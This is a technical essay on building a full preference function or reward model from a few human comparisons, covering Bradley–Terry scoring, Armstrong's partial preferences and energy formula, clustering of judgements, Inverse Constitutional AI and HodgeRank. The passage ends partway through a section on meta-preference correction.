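# Extending a few human preference judgements to a full preference function

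## What a few judgements settle and what they leave open

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences ask people which of two outputs is better. They can ask about only a small fraction of the cases the system will handle, so they need a rule that extends those answers to the rest. The methods for building such a rule come mostly from statistics and machine learning. A 2019 proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from an account of what a preference is.

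Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the 7:40 train will run tomorrow and compares several replies. She prefers reply A, a short answer with a strike warning, to reply B, the same text without the warning. She also prefers reply C, a one-line answer, to reply D, which spreads the same answer over five paragraphs. These judgements don't settle whether she would prefer B or reply E, which is five paragraphs long and includes a careful account of the strike. The first judgement counts in favour of E and the second counts against it, but neither shows how much she values information about the strike relative to brevity.

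Each of her statements is a *partial judgement*, a person's statement that one case is better than another, covering only those cases or one aspect of them. A *comparison* is a partial judgement recorded as a pair with the preferred case marked. If she prefers A to B and B to C, most methods assume that she also prefers A to C, a property called transitivity. A *partial order* is a transitive ranking that never puts two different cases each above the other, but may leave some pairs unranked. A *complete ordering* ranks every pair.

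A *utility function* gives each case a number, with higher numbers for better cases. More generally, a *full preference function* is any rule that gives every case in a stated domain a score, and so orders every pair. When somebody builds one from partial judgements, it is an *extension* of those judgements, including what it implies about cases nobody judged. The usual extension in machine learning is a *reward model*, a model trained to score an AI system's outputs as a stand-in for human preference. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, describes the reward model as an attempt to map text on a screen to a single number.

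An order does not fix the numbers. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank three cases exactly as scores of 300, 2 and 1 do. To give the distances a meaning, most reward modelling relies on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each choice as partly a matter of chance and ties the chance to the gap between two scores, written here as s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

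In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the person picks A with a probability of about 0.73. A gap of 2 raises that to 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

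### How many answers it would take

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a complete ordering. The difficulty is that a few judgements are consistent with many complete orderings.

Five replies can be ranked in 120 different orders. The judgement that A is better than B rules out half of these, and the judgement that C is better than D rules out half of the rest, which leaves 30. Reply E takes each of the five places in six of the 30, so the two comparisons give no information about E. A ranks above D in 25 of the 30, but this is evidence that the woman prefers A to D only if we assume that all 30 orders are equally likely, and she never said they were.

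How much a third answer helps depends on which pair she is asked to compare. If she ranks B above C, the four replies form a single chain and only five orderings remain, one for each place E could take, but if she ranks C above B, 25 remain. A question about A and C would leave 15 whichever way she answered, so it is the safer question.

With a thousand cases there are 499,500 pairs. Nobody has to ask about all of them, because transitivity supplies most of the answers for free. A thousand cases can stand in 1000! orders (1000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number still in play. Any sorting method therefore needs, in the worst case, at least log₂(1000!) answers, which comes to about 8,530. That is 1.7 per cent of the pairs. At thirty seconds an answer it means about 71 hours of work, where the full set would take more than 4,000. (The bound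 can be slightly too low. For twelve cases the formula gives 29 answers, and the true minimum is 30.)

Sorting solves the problem only for a fixed list, and only if the person never slips or changes her mind. Each new case takes about ten more answers, and a chatbot's domain is every text it might produce. Sorting also uses only the person's answers and ignores what the replies contain, so it can't place a reply that nobody has asked her about. To estimate where reply E ranks before the woman has judged it, a method has to use what E contains.

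### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to construct a utility function for one person from that person's many small and often conflicting preferences. He explained the project in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The project starts from a negative result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where Mindermann and Armstrong argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what somebody wants when nobody knows how rational that person is. A man who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and his moves are the same either way. As the paper's title indicates, favouring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

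Armstrong therefore locates preferences inside people's mental models, the small pictures they form of a situation when they think about it. He admits that the facts do not require this definition. A *partial preference* contrasts situations that differ along one axis within such a model, with everything else held constant. His example in the interview is a person who is going to the cinema and would like to bring a friend. The model contains the film, the person, and the friend's presence or absence. The preference would stay the same even if the rest of the universe were quite different.

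Each partial preference also has a weight, its intensity relative to the person's other preferences. Armstrong's post *One step hypotheticals* combines direction and weight in one function, J(s, t), where s and t are two sets of states in the person's model. The function satisfies J(s, t) = −J(t, s). Its sign shows which set the person prefers, and its size gives the weight, which Armstrong calls "difficult-to-define". J is undefined for most pairs.

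He tried several formal definitions of partial preferences in 2019. The first, in *Partial preferences and models*, splits a world into a foreground and a background, and compares two foregrounds, such as a chocolate ice cream and a kick in the groin, against the same background. He concedes in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* that this definition cannot express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which compares far more than two situations. There he tried a preorder, a looser kind of ordering that permits ties and even circles, but then decided that it permitted too much. The version in *Toy model piece #4* uses an operation that changes one feature of a world, and ranks the original world above the changed one. If the operation is "remove one person", repeating it produces an ordered chain of worlds. The operation has to be one-to-one, so a preference for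 apples over both bananas and peaches counts as two partial preferences.

The same post gives an example that matters for any extension. It considers an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars. Removing one person makes sense in each case, but an idyllic village of several trillion people does not. Even for a preference as simple as this, the "everything else equal" clause holds for small changes and fails for large ones.

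In Armstrong's account, a preference is partial in two senses. It covers only a small part of the world, and it is only one of the many things the person cares about. Extending it removes only the first limit. For instance, a fear of being mugged might extend to an aversion to pain, violence, violation and theft in every possible world. The extended preference gives every world a score, so it is a full preference function by the definition above, but it takes no account of friendship or music. Capturing all of a person's preferences requires many such extensions and some way to combine them.

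Even then, the judgements may leave open comparisons that practically everyone would make the same way, since people often don't state preferences that are obvious. A commenter on Armstrong's preorder post gave two judgements as an example. The first was that more social connection is better once everybody has food, water and shelter, and the second was that a person in extreme poverty is better off in a country with a good safety net. The first ranks comfortable worlds and the second ranks desperate ones. Neither compares a comfortable world with a desperate one, and Armstrong's procedure at the time gave both groups the same average score. The commenter called this very bad, which seems right.

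In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, even a perfect extension of a person's preferences could miss part of what that person values.

### Getting a judgement on record

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's partial preferences as simple statements that A is better than B, each with a context attached. Most comparison records leave out the context. The woman with the train preferred A to B, but her choice alone doesn't show whether she valued its honesty, valued its usefulness, or found a warning considerate. Any of these reasons would lead her to prefer A to B, but they would lead to different choices between other replies.

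A judgement that one option is better than another also doesn't record how much better it is. A labelling form can recover some of this information by offering "slightly better" and "much better", if people use the words consistently. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning*, where Armstrong applies his method to an imaginary sorting robot, doubts that they do. The commenter argues that people have trouble keeping to one scale when the values at stake differ by several orders of magnitude, and that they may not notice.

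A judge may say that two cases are equally good, say that they can't be compared, or never be asked about them. Only the first is a reason to give the two cases the same score. A form with only two buttons, one for each case, makes the judge choose arbitrarily in either of the first two situations. The basic Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability, because the probabilities of the two choices add up to one.

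A person may answer the same question differently on different days. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, invents a set of prices that somebody might put on a small violin. The prices average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question includes the (accurate) word "handmade". The prices alone don't show whether the evening price is the real one, or whether the person cares about handmade things or was only briefly swayed by the word. Armstrong would consult the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. If the person would rather not be swayed by such words, the effect counts as an error, and otherwise it counts as part of what the person wants. Many statistical treatments skip that step and average the variation away as noise.

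The same ambiguity returns when several people label the same pair. Say that seven out of ten annotators choose A. Perhaps all ten share one mild preference and each would pick A about 70 per cent of the time. Or perhaps seven people firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 0.85 to both groups. *Annotator noise* is the right name for the first situation, in which answers scatter around a common view, and a poor name for the second, in which there is no common view for them to scatter around. Asking the same ten people again would usually tell the two apart, because firm preferences repeat themselves. With a single answer from each person, the data look identical. (Wrong labels also do damage later, when a model trains on them.)

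Asking people more questions can change their preferences. Lambert notes that the way a screen displays the options influences the choice, and that preferences shift as a person labels many examples in a row, although the usual model treats the answers as independent. Armstrong's remedy is the *one-step hypothetical*, a short question or prompt that makes a person imagine a situation and judge it, without a long description or argument that could push the answer one way. He considers every such question the person could have been asked within a short period, perhaps a week, and wants the answer they would have given to each if it had been the first one asked.

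Nobody can collect that set of answers, since only one question can come first. For the violin, Armstrong expects one or two usable answers before the questioning itself changes the person's attitude. An AI system would have to estimate the rest, either from a good model of the person's brain or from patterns in how that person values other objects. A commenter wondered whether later answers should count for more, since people who think longer about a subject usually end up with better opinions. That seems a fair point about prices but a weaker one about leading questions. The method cannot by itself distinguish reflection from manipulation, so as a precaution it stays close to the first reaction.

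Another commenter asked whether unfamiliar questions, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a living tribe were found tomorrow, reveal hidden preferences or force people to make them up on the spot. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects answers to unfamiliar questions to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday ones, but not to be random, and he counts the pattern of contradictions as information.

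A short question can also need a long answer. *Simple and composite partial preferences* discusses whether ten firefighters should have entered the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. Armstrong considers the value of medieval objects, the feelings of believers, the risks that firefighters accept as part of the job and the years of life they might lose, and tentatively answers no. He classes this answer as a collection of partial preferences held together by a piece of reasoning. A record of only "no" would omit nearly all of it, including his remark that a lower risk would change his mind.

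### From records to a rule

To extend records like these, one must first group the judgements that concern the same thing, then fit a scale to each group and combine the scales. To score cases that nobody judged, one can spread the scores along links between similar cases, train a model on the labelled cases to label the others, or fill one person's gaps with other people's answers. Each stage needs a check that the rule has not just memorised the few judgements it started from. Labels that depend on words such as "natural" or "biased" need separate treatment, because the word's meaning may not carry over to a new case.

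All of this work assumes that similar cases deserve similar judgements. Without that assumption, reply E could go anywhere in the order. Even with it, one still has to say which similarities count, since E resembles D in its length and A in its warning. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong says that "No situation is exactly analogous to another", and gives the example of an elected leader who starts to govern in an authoritarian way. This has features of both tyranny, which people should resist, and democracy, which they should put up with until the next election. On his account, people who have never considered such a case have no partial preference about it yet, and the one they form will depend partly on which comparison they hear first.

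## Grouping judgements that concern the same thing

Suppose a man won't walk down a certain alley because he is afraid of muggers. A rule that marks down only this alley and gives every other case the same score fits everything he has said, but it is useless. Armstrong warns against such rules. To avoid them, he first groups partial preferences that concern closely related concepts, then extends each group as a whole. The man's fear of muggers belongs with his dislike of fights and his habit of locking his bicycle, so it should extend to violence and theft but not to brick walls or puddles, even though the alley has those too.

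Several judgements together can show which features of the alley mattered, because the alley and the unlocked bicycle share almost nothing except the thief.

Armstrong expected ordinary clustering methods to be able to group these judgements. A commenter objected that no such method could be used to determine which physical systems have the positive conscious experiences that somebody wishes for. Armstrong agreed, but he attributed the difficulty to the question of what the words refer to rather than to the grouping.

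### Describing judgements and measuring distance

A clustering method works on judgements represented as lists of numbers. Someone can choose features by hand and score every case on them, or a language model can turn the text of each case into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. A model's internal activations can be used instead. Because a comparison contains two texts, people often subtract one embedding from the other, which removes most of what the texts share. Replies A and B to the train question differ only in the strike warning, so the difference between their embeddings should mostly reflect the warning.

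The next choice is how to measure the distance between judgements. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, while cosine similarity measures only how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Both have trouble with contradictory judgements. If the woman prefers a short reply on Monday and a long one on Tuesday, the two differences (preferred reply minus rejected reply) point in roughly opposite directions, so the judgements are very dissimilar by either measure, even though both are about length. To group judgements by subject, a method has to ignore the sign while forming the groups, then restore it to work out which direction she prefers. This puts the contradictory judgements in the same group, where somebody can see that they conflict.

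The most common clustering algorithm is *k-means*. The user chooses a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each judgement to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries to make this sum small:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for judgement i, and m(i) is the centre of its group. The smallest possible sum never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when every judgement has its own group, so the user can't choose k from the sum alone. A better way to choose k is to test how well the groups predict judgements that weren't used to form them.

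Finally, someone has to name each group and check the name. The usual check is to give the name to a person or a model and see whether they can use it to identify other members of the group.

### Eight ways home

Suppose the man tells us whether he would rather walk or take a taxi on each of eight evening routes home. We describe each route by two features.

| Route | Dark and enclosed | Risk of robbery or attack | He prefers to |
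|---|---|---|---|
| Alley behind a nightclub at closing time | yes | yes | take a taxi |
| Underpass where a gang meets | yes | yes | take a taxi |
| Long foot tunnel with a guard at each end | yes | no | take a taxi |
| Unlit lane past his sister's house | yes | no | walk |
| Floodlit square where football fans are fighting | no | yes | take a taxi |
| Bright night market with pickpockets | no | yes | walk |
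| Main shopping street | no | no | walk |
| Seafront promenade | no | no | walk |

K-means can sort the routes into two groups if each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0. If darkness counts twice as much as risk in the squared distance, separating the dark routes from the bright ones gives the lowest sum of squared distances, 2, compared with 4 for dividing the routes by risk. If risk counts double, the figures swap and the algorithm separates the risky routes from the safe ones. Both weightings are reasonable. A description of a route consists mostly of words about the place, so an embedding of the descriptions could easily give darkness the greater weight. An embedding of the man's reasons might well give more weight to risk.

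Now he has to get home along a narrow lane in a quiet village during a power cut. The lane is dark but safe. If we group routes by darkness, the lane joins four dark routes, and he would take a taxi for three of them, so the rule predicts a taxi. If we group them by risk, the lane joins four safe routes, and he would walk three of them, so the rule predicts that he walks. His answers don't favour either grouping, since each matches six of the eight answers.

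Changing the number of groups doesn't help. A single group contains four taxis and four walks, and predicts nothing. With four groups, one for each combination of features, the village lane joins the guarded tunnel and his sister's lane, where his answers differ. Eight groups simply repeat what he said. (With several hundred judgements, four groups might well be the best choice, because each would hold enough answers to outweigh an odd one.)

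It would help to ask him why he avoids the tunnel. If he hates tunnels, that judgement concerns something else and belongs in another group. Grouping by risk then matches six of the remaining seven answers and grouping by darkness matches five, so recording this one reason is enough to break the tie.

### Labels taken from meta-preferences

K-means is *unsupervised*, meaning that nobody tells it what the groups should be. A *supervised* method starts from labelled examples and learns where one category ends and the next begins, so it extends the labels to new cases. Armstrong suggested that such labels could come from meta-preferences. Somebody who says "I would like to be free of bias" has some idea of what a bias is. If the wish is strong enough, it makes sense to sort that person's other preferences by whether they are biases.

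Grouping by meta-preference can put together preferences about different topics. Suppose the person who priced the violin regards being swayed by the word "handmade" as a bias, and regards favouring job applicants with familiar surnames as another. Those two preferences belong in the same group, while the person's liking for the violin's tone belongs in a different one. Armstrong also lets a meta-preference against such biases lower the weight of the preferences in the group.

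The weakness is that the labels come from the person whose biases are in question. Someone who sincerely wants to be unbiased may not recognise a favourite prejudice as a prejudice, and the sorting will then leave it in place.

Developers can supply the categories too. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. They then added four features they chose themselves: the reply's length, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is, and how closely it matches the prompt. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The models scored below 0.74 on text alone and up to 0.84 with the added features.

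That is a large gain from four numbers. But one of them is length, and many people would call a preference for longer replies a bias. A label can improve prediction even if the annotators wouldn't endorse it as a reason.

### Recovering themes from recorded choices

Most preference datasets contain thousands of choices but no reasons or meta-preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover the themes behind these choices. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges texts by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find, from a set of judgements, the short list of principles that best enables a language model to reproduce those judgements.

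A language model first reads each pair, with the chosen text marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Because it handles each pair separately, the same principle appears in many wordings. K-means then groups the principles by their embeddings, and the procedure keeps one at random from each group. The model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for one text, for the other, or for "not relevant". The procedure discards principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top few become the constitution.

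So the method clusters explanations rather than cases. This helps with the alley problem, because "avoid places where somebody might rob me" and "avoid leaving things where somebody might steal them" are similar sentences about very different scenes. But the explanations are a model's guesses, and Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle may fit people's choices without having guided them, and that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

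Choosing the number of groups is difficult here too. Findeis and colleagues found that with too few clusters a good principle may never be tested, while too many let duplicates through. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises picking a principle at random from each group, since the pick can be overly specific, misrepresent its group and displace a better principle. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, generated 400 candidate principles per dataset and clustered them down to 100. When they plotted the candidates from one dataset, a single cluster dominated. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) selects principles by *coding rate*, roughly the amount of information needed to describe a set. A near-duplicate adds little to the coding rate, so this method favours a compact set of different principles.

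It isn't clear how much the clustering contributes. When Findeis and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell on two of their four test datasets and rose on the other two. They suspect that repeating a principle helps when the principle goes against the model's tendencies. When they removed the testing and filtering, accuracy fell on all four datasets. At least in this method, checking the principles against the choices seems to matter more than grouping them.

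K-means also puts each item in exactly one group, but a choice between two replies rarely concerns only one thing. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, avoid this limit with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that rewrites each embedding difference as a mixture of a few features from a fixed list. Their list has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, so one judgement can belong to several groups. Longer lists mostly produced overlapping features, with little gain in accuracy. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets.

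The features initially have no descriptions. To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs in which that feature is strong. A second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which reply fits the description better, and they keep the description only if those marks correlate with the feature's values. They also compared the features with explanations that some annotators had written for their choices, which the method had not used. An active feature matched 60.4 per cent of these explanations, while four random inactive features matched 33.3 per cent. Much of the 60.4 per cent could therefore be chance, but the gap is good evidence that the features resemble reasons people would give.

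Knowing what a group of judgements is about is not enough to tell whether people like or dislike that thing. For example, flippant jokes raised a reply's predicted chance of winning in data from Reddit and LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbots, but lowered it in the HH-RLHF dataset.

Grouping judgements does not show how far their verdict should extend. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. General hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model that applied the same dislike to a question about home insulation, where sustainability can be relevant, would be extending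 the verdict too far.

Once a group of judgements has a name, people can also decide not to follow the preference it expresses. The strongest feature in the LMArena data was a dislike of refusals, often when the other reply was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was largest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent on a safety test, up from 8.9 per cent (guessing would give 25), and did about as well as before on everything else. This resembles Armstrong's use of meta-preferences, except that the researchers, not the voters, decided what counted as an error.

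### Predicting held-out judgements

A theme that only describes past choices is of little use for extending them to new ones. The usual test is to set some judgements aside, find themes in the rest, and use those themes to predict the ones set aside.

Findeis and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four annotators had each labelled. They drew constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. A model with a constitution did about as well as the same model without one. This was a poor test of the constitutions, because the model's judgements already matched most of the annotators' preferences. So they reversed every label and repeated the test. The model then matched 27 per cent of the held-out labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. With 324 comparisons for each step, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

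This is evidence that a short list of principles drawn from judged cases can help predict judgements on new ones. But the tastes were artificial, and the result depended on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

The method can also work from very few judgements, at least as a description. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two LMArena users who had made only 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution improved predictions for its own user but not for the other. With so few choices they held nothing back, so the result shows that the two users differ but not that either constitution would predict that user's next choice. (Grouping the users themselves is a different task.)

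Inverse Constitutional AI has only modest success at predicting held-out choices on ordinary labels. Clifford and colleagues ran it on three datasets with six sets of models, and it predicted 64.5 per cent of these choices on average. They also tested a refined version, which discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after showing the model where they succeed and fail. The refined principles covered more cases and were individually somewhat more accurate, but the average rose only to 65.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

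In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) first tested their method on 200 cover letters they generated for a software job, with 16 relevant features planted in them, such as years of experience. A language model compared the letters in pairs and noted how they differed, and a second step grouped these notes into shared features. A statistical model related to Bradley–Terry then scored each letter on each feature. It also used the fact that a comparison didn't mention a feature, since the judge probably saw little difference in it. Removing features with unreliable scores reduced the number from 32 to 21. The method recovered all 16 planted features at a cost of $3.45, while a strong model that read all the letters at once recovered 13 for $0.26.

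They then moved to real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds, and the advantage nearly vanished. Sixteen discovered features correctly predicted the more persuasive of two replies in 62.1 per cent of 800 held-out pairs. Features that a model proposed without reading any of the arguments did so in 61.3 per cent, and counting words was right in 59.3 per cent. Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way. The discovered features are readable, and they performed as well as an opaque embedding with 3,072 dimensions. But the experiment gives little reason to think that finding features in the data predicts much better than guessing them in advance.

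Readable themes also miss some of what can be predicted about people's choices. In the datasets Movva and colleagues studied, their features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained directly on the choices. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared the two approaches to grouping on 27,734 pairs of replies, using verdicts from three language models instead of people. Features found without the verdicts gave AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67. Features taken from a network trained to predict the verdicts gave 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had a description that passed the check, compared with 18 for the best unsupervised method. The higher scores may not be due entirely to the verdicts, because the trained network also used the prompts and could combine features in more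 complicated ways.

A preference function needs more than a good list of themes. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model acting as judge and to a simple majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed on only 73.4 per cent of held-out pairs. Refining the principles raised this to 78.4 per cent. The models also applied individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed about 72 per cent of the time on which reply it favoured, while a single model agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. Clearer wording might reduce this disagreement, but it would not determine how much each theme counts when two of them conflict, as brevity and the strike warning do in replies B and E.

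## Fitting a scale to comparisons and combining several scales

To turn a group of judgements about one theme into a scale, a method has to look for the scores that fit them most closely. People's answers usually conflict, so no set of scores matches all of them.

### Least squares

Suppose a critic compares films in pairs and says how many stars better the winner is. Film A beats film B by 2 stars, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. The answers conflict, because the first two imply that A beats C by 3.

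The standard remedy is *least squares*, which picks the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²

Here y(i, j) is the margin by which the critic put film i above film j, s(i) and s(j) are the two films' scores, and the sum covers every pair she compared. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can make the scores average zero. The best-fitting scores are then 1 for A, −1/3 for B and −2/3 for C.

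We can check a film's score by averaging the scores its own comparisons imply. For A, the comparison with B implies −1/3 + 2 = 5/3, and the comparison with C implies −2/3 + 1 = 1/3. Their average is 1.

| Comparison | Critic's margin | Fitted margin | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |

The *residual* is the critic's margin minus the fitted margin. Her margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, so no set of scores can remove this discrepancy. Least squares spreads it evenly over the three comparisons.

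The residuals show that an answer is wrong, but only the critic can say which one. Changing any one of the three answers by 2 would make them consistent. If A and B are really equal, they tie for first place. If C really beats B by 1, the order becomes A, C, B. If A really beats C by 3, the order stays the same and the gaps grow.

The residuals are also worth keeping because they show when her preferences are circular. If A beat B by 1, B beat C by 1 and C beat A by 1, all three films would score zero, just as they would if she thought them equally good.

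Jiang and colleagues developed this approach into a method called HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). They treat the cases as points and the comparisons as lines between them, then split the recorded margins into three parts. The first consists of differences between scores and gives the overall ranking. The second contains conflicts around triangles, such as the one between the three films. The third, the *harmonic* part, contains conflicts around longer loops that no triangles fill in. For example, if four films were compared in a ring and each beat the next by 1, the conflict would be purely harmonic, and checking three films at a time would not reveal it.

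The sum of the squared margins is the sum of squares from the scores plus that from the triangle. For the critic, the total is 6, with 14/3 from the scores and 4/3 from the triangle, so about 22 per cent of the total is circular.

A commenter on the post *Inferring utility functions* points out that this split is unique and that anyone can compute it directly, without a neural network. When somebody has compared every pair once, each case's score amounts to its average margin, a version of the Borda count used in voting. HodgeRank extends this to data where some pairs are missing and some are compared more often than others. The margins can also come from choices instead of star ratings. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) lists several statistical models that do this conversion, including Bradley–Terry.

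Jiang and colleagues suggest locating conflicts by minimising absolute rather than squared errors, which tends to concentrate the error in a few comparisons. This doesn't help with only three comparisons, because the smallest possible total is 2 whether the error is all in one comparison or spread across them.

### Comparisons with no link between them

Now the critic compares two documentaries, D and E, and says D is better by 1 star. She has compared neither of them with A, B or C. Least squares puts D 1 star above E, but it can't determine where the pair belongs relative to the other films, because moving D and E up or down together leaves every error unchanged.

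One convention is to give both groups the same average score. D then scores 1/2 and E scores −1/2, so the full order is A, D, B, E, C. Adding one point to both documentaries' scores would change the order to D, A, E, B, C, which fits her answers equally well. Six of the ten pairs have one film from each group, so only the convention determines their order.

One comparison between the two groups settles all six if it includes a margin. If A beats D by 1, then D scores 0 and E scores −1, which puts E below C. Knowing only that A is better than D would rule out just some of the possible positions. In general, fixing the positions of k separate groups takes k − 1 comparisons between groups, each with a margin.

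The linking comparison always fits perfectly because it belongs to no loop. If the critic gets it wrong, her mistake misplaces a whole group without showing up in the residuals. A second link is worth asking for because it closes a loop and can expose the error.

Another defect of the equal-average convention is that adding one item can change how the others rank. Suppose she adds a documentary, F, that loses to E by 10. To keep the group's average at zero, D has to rise to 4 and E to 3, so both now rank above A, even though she has said nothing new about how A, D and E compare.

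### Armstrong's energy formula

Armstrong met the same problems when he tried to combine partial preferences. His earlier method turned each preference into a small utility function and added them up. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* he explains why this fails. Suppose there are five preferences of equal weight: P over Q, Q over R, P over R, Q over S, and Q over T. Each preference adds half a point to its winner and takes half a point from its loser. P and Q both end with 1 point, although P won the only comparison between them. One more preference for Q over another outcome would put Q ahead of P, simply because Q appears in more comparisons.

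His replacement treats the weight of a preference as the distance it tries to create between two outcomes. He calls the total mismatch the *energy* of a utility function U, and chooses the U with the least energy. When each preference concerns one pair, the energy is:

Σᵢ wᵢ (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))²

Preference i ranks outcome Hᵢ above outcome Gᵢ with weight wᵢ. If a preference covers many pairs, Armstrong averages the squared errors over the pairs before multiplying by wᵢ.

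This is least squares with each weight used twice, as the margin and as the importance of getting that margin right. Armstrong says the two generally go together in people. I doubt they always do, because the critic might be certain that one film is only half a star better than another.

 HodgeRank keeps the two apart, since how often people compared a pair can set its importance.

With Q fixed at 0, the formula gives 2/3 for P, −2/3 for R, and −1 for S and T. P is now above Q, as it should be. But S is below R, although Q beat both by the same margin and nobody compared R with S. This happens because the extra comparison between P and R pulled R's score closer to Q's, and no similar comparison affected S.

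When groups of outcomes have no link between them, Armstrong gives each group the same average. A reader of the post asked why, and Armstrong answered that no information currently distinguishes the groups. That is a reason not to favour either group, but equal averages can still favour one, as the dreadful documentary shows.

### The robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019) applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot. Blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot can pick them up and drop them on the floor or into bins. The episode ends after a thousand time steps. Someone asks the robot about its preferences in many phrasings, and its answers vary, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

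| Comparison | Rube, at first | Blegg, at first | Rube, corrected | Blegg, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each place on the belt over the next one to the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot also has tiny preferences between floor tiles, with a weight of 0.001. Armstrong assumes that a learning algorithm would classify these as unimportant and would group different phrasings of the same question together. He admits that he simply asserts this, and that a real algorithm would improve this part of the example most.

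The rube weights conflict. The direct comparison puts the right bin 20 above the wrong one, but the two steps through the floor add up to 24. If the floor scores 0, the right bin v and the wrong bin −v, the energy is lowest at:

v = (20² + 12²) / (2 × 20 + 12) = 10.46

The rube value of 10.46 lies between the 10 that the direct comparison implies and the 12 that the floor comparisons imply. The same sum for bleggs gives 8.60. The robot's first utility function therefore adds 10.46 for each rube in the right bin and 8.60 for each blegg, subtracts the same amounts for objects in the wrong bin, and includes a term for objects on the belt.

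All the blegg weights are 3 lower than the rube weights, so the belt term's weight would fall from 2 to −1. Armstrong doesn't allow negative weights, so he sets it to zero, and the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt. It still prefers each place on the belt to the next one along. The places on the belt are now linked to each other but not to the floor, like the two documentaries.

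The equal-average convention then values a blegg at 2, 1, 0 and −1 along the belt from left to right, and at −2 once it has left the room. Armstrong says that the common-sense values would be 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. Under the convention's values, a robot with no time left to reach a bin should move a blegg from the floor to the start of the belt. One more judgement, that a blegg is as good at the start of the belt as on the floor, would give the common-sense values.

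### Correction by meta-preferences

Armstrong corrects the function differently, by giving the robot two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

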